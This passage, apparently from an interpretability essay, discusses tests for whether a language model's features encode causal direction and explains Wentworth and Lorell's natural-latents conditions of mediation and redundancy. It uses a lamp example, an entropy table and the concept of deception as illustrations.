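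A feature for the direction of causation should have a different value in each description. Swapping its value from one description into the other should change the answer about switching X on, from 0.9 to 0.5 or the reverse, but leave the answer about seeing X on at 0.9. If both answers change, the feature probably represents the strength of the association. The descriptions should also vary in wording, and some should convey the direction only by reporting an experiment, so that a feature that only tracks which lamp comes first in the sentence doesn't pass the test.

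A literature search found no feature or probe that passes every test of this kind. Ding and Zhang's probe has the most thorough controls, but its success depended on which templates they fitted it on. It is good evidence that activations carry information about the causal relations a text describes, though not yet that the model uses one general representation of causation to answer questions.

The model could still spread information about causes over many features, or compute the direction of causation separately for each kind of question. In either case, "causation" would be the wrong name for any single feature.

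### When two learners must share a concept

Even if text contains enough information to identify a concept, a model might predict the text equally well using quite different internal variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

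Alice has this guarantee if her latent meets two conditions. Mediation means that the observations are independent once the latent is known, so it accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that each observation is enough by itself to determine the latent:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Here $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing $X_1$. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Their main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about a distant one.

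Bob's latent must also mediate, so any information shared by the two observations has to pass through it. Alice's latent is shared information because it can be read from either observation alone, so Bob's latent must determine it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each mediates trivially. For Bob's latent to determine Alice's in both cases, each observation must determine Alice's latent on its own, which is the redundancy condition. When the conditions hold approximately, so does the theorem.

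Applied to the lamps, the theorem shows what kind of text would force learners to agree about causal direction. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two separate batches of records from the same machine, and let the latent be the direction of causation, with both directions equally likely at first. Once the direction is known, the batches are independent, so mediation holds. Redundancy depends on what the batches contain:

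| Each batch contains | Uncertainty about the direction after one batch |
|---|---|
| Any number of passive records | 1 bit (no progress) |
| 10 reports of switching X on | 0.24 bits |
| 100 reports of switching X on | Less than 0.0001 bits |

If learners have only passive records, the direction is not a natural latent, and two learners could disagree about it forever while making the same predictions. Many reports of experiments make it very nearly a natural latent, so any learner that predicts the reports equally well, and whose latents explain what the batches have in common, must have information that almost determines the direction.

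This is the best theoretical reason to expect that a text-trained model could share an abstract concept with people, but its assumptions are strong. The two learners must make the same predictions, and a language model and a person don't predict the same things. Natural latents also don't always exist. For example, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two halves of a novel, "deception" meets neither condition well. The first half may end before anyone lies, and the halves share characters, places and style that deception does not explain.

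Deception could come closer to being natural over a different set of observations, such as the lies one person tells to several people who never meet. Each lie might reveal the same plan, and the plan might explain most of what the lies have in common. In that case, learners would have to share the concept of that person's plan to mislead, which is narrower than "deception" in general.

Even a perfect natural latent might not appear as a single feature. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, but that function could be complicated and combine thousands of neurons. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different networks converge on similar internal representations, but SAE dictionaries trained on the same model can differ in most of their features. Two learners can therefore share a concept even if every method for dividing their activations into features splits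 it differently.
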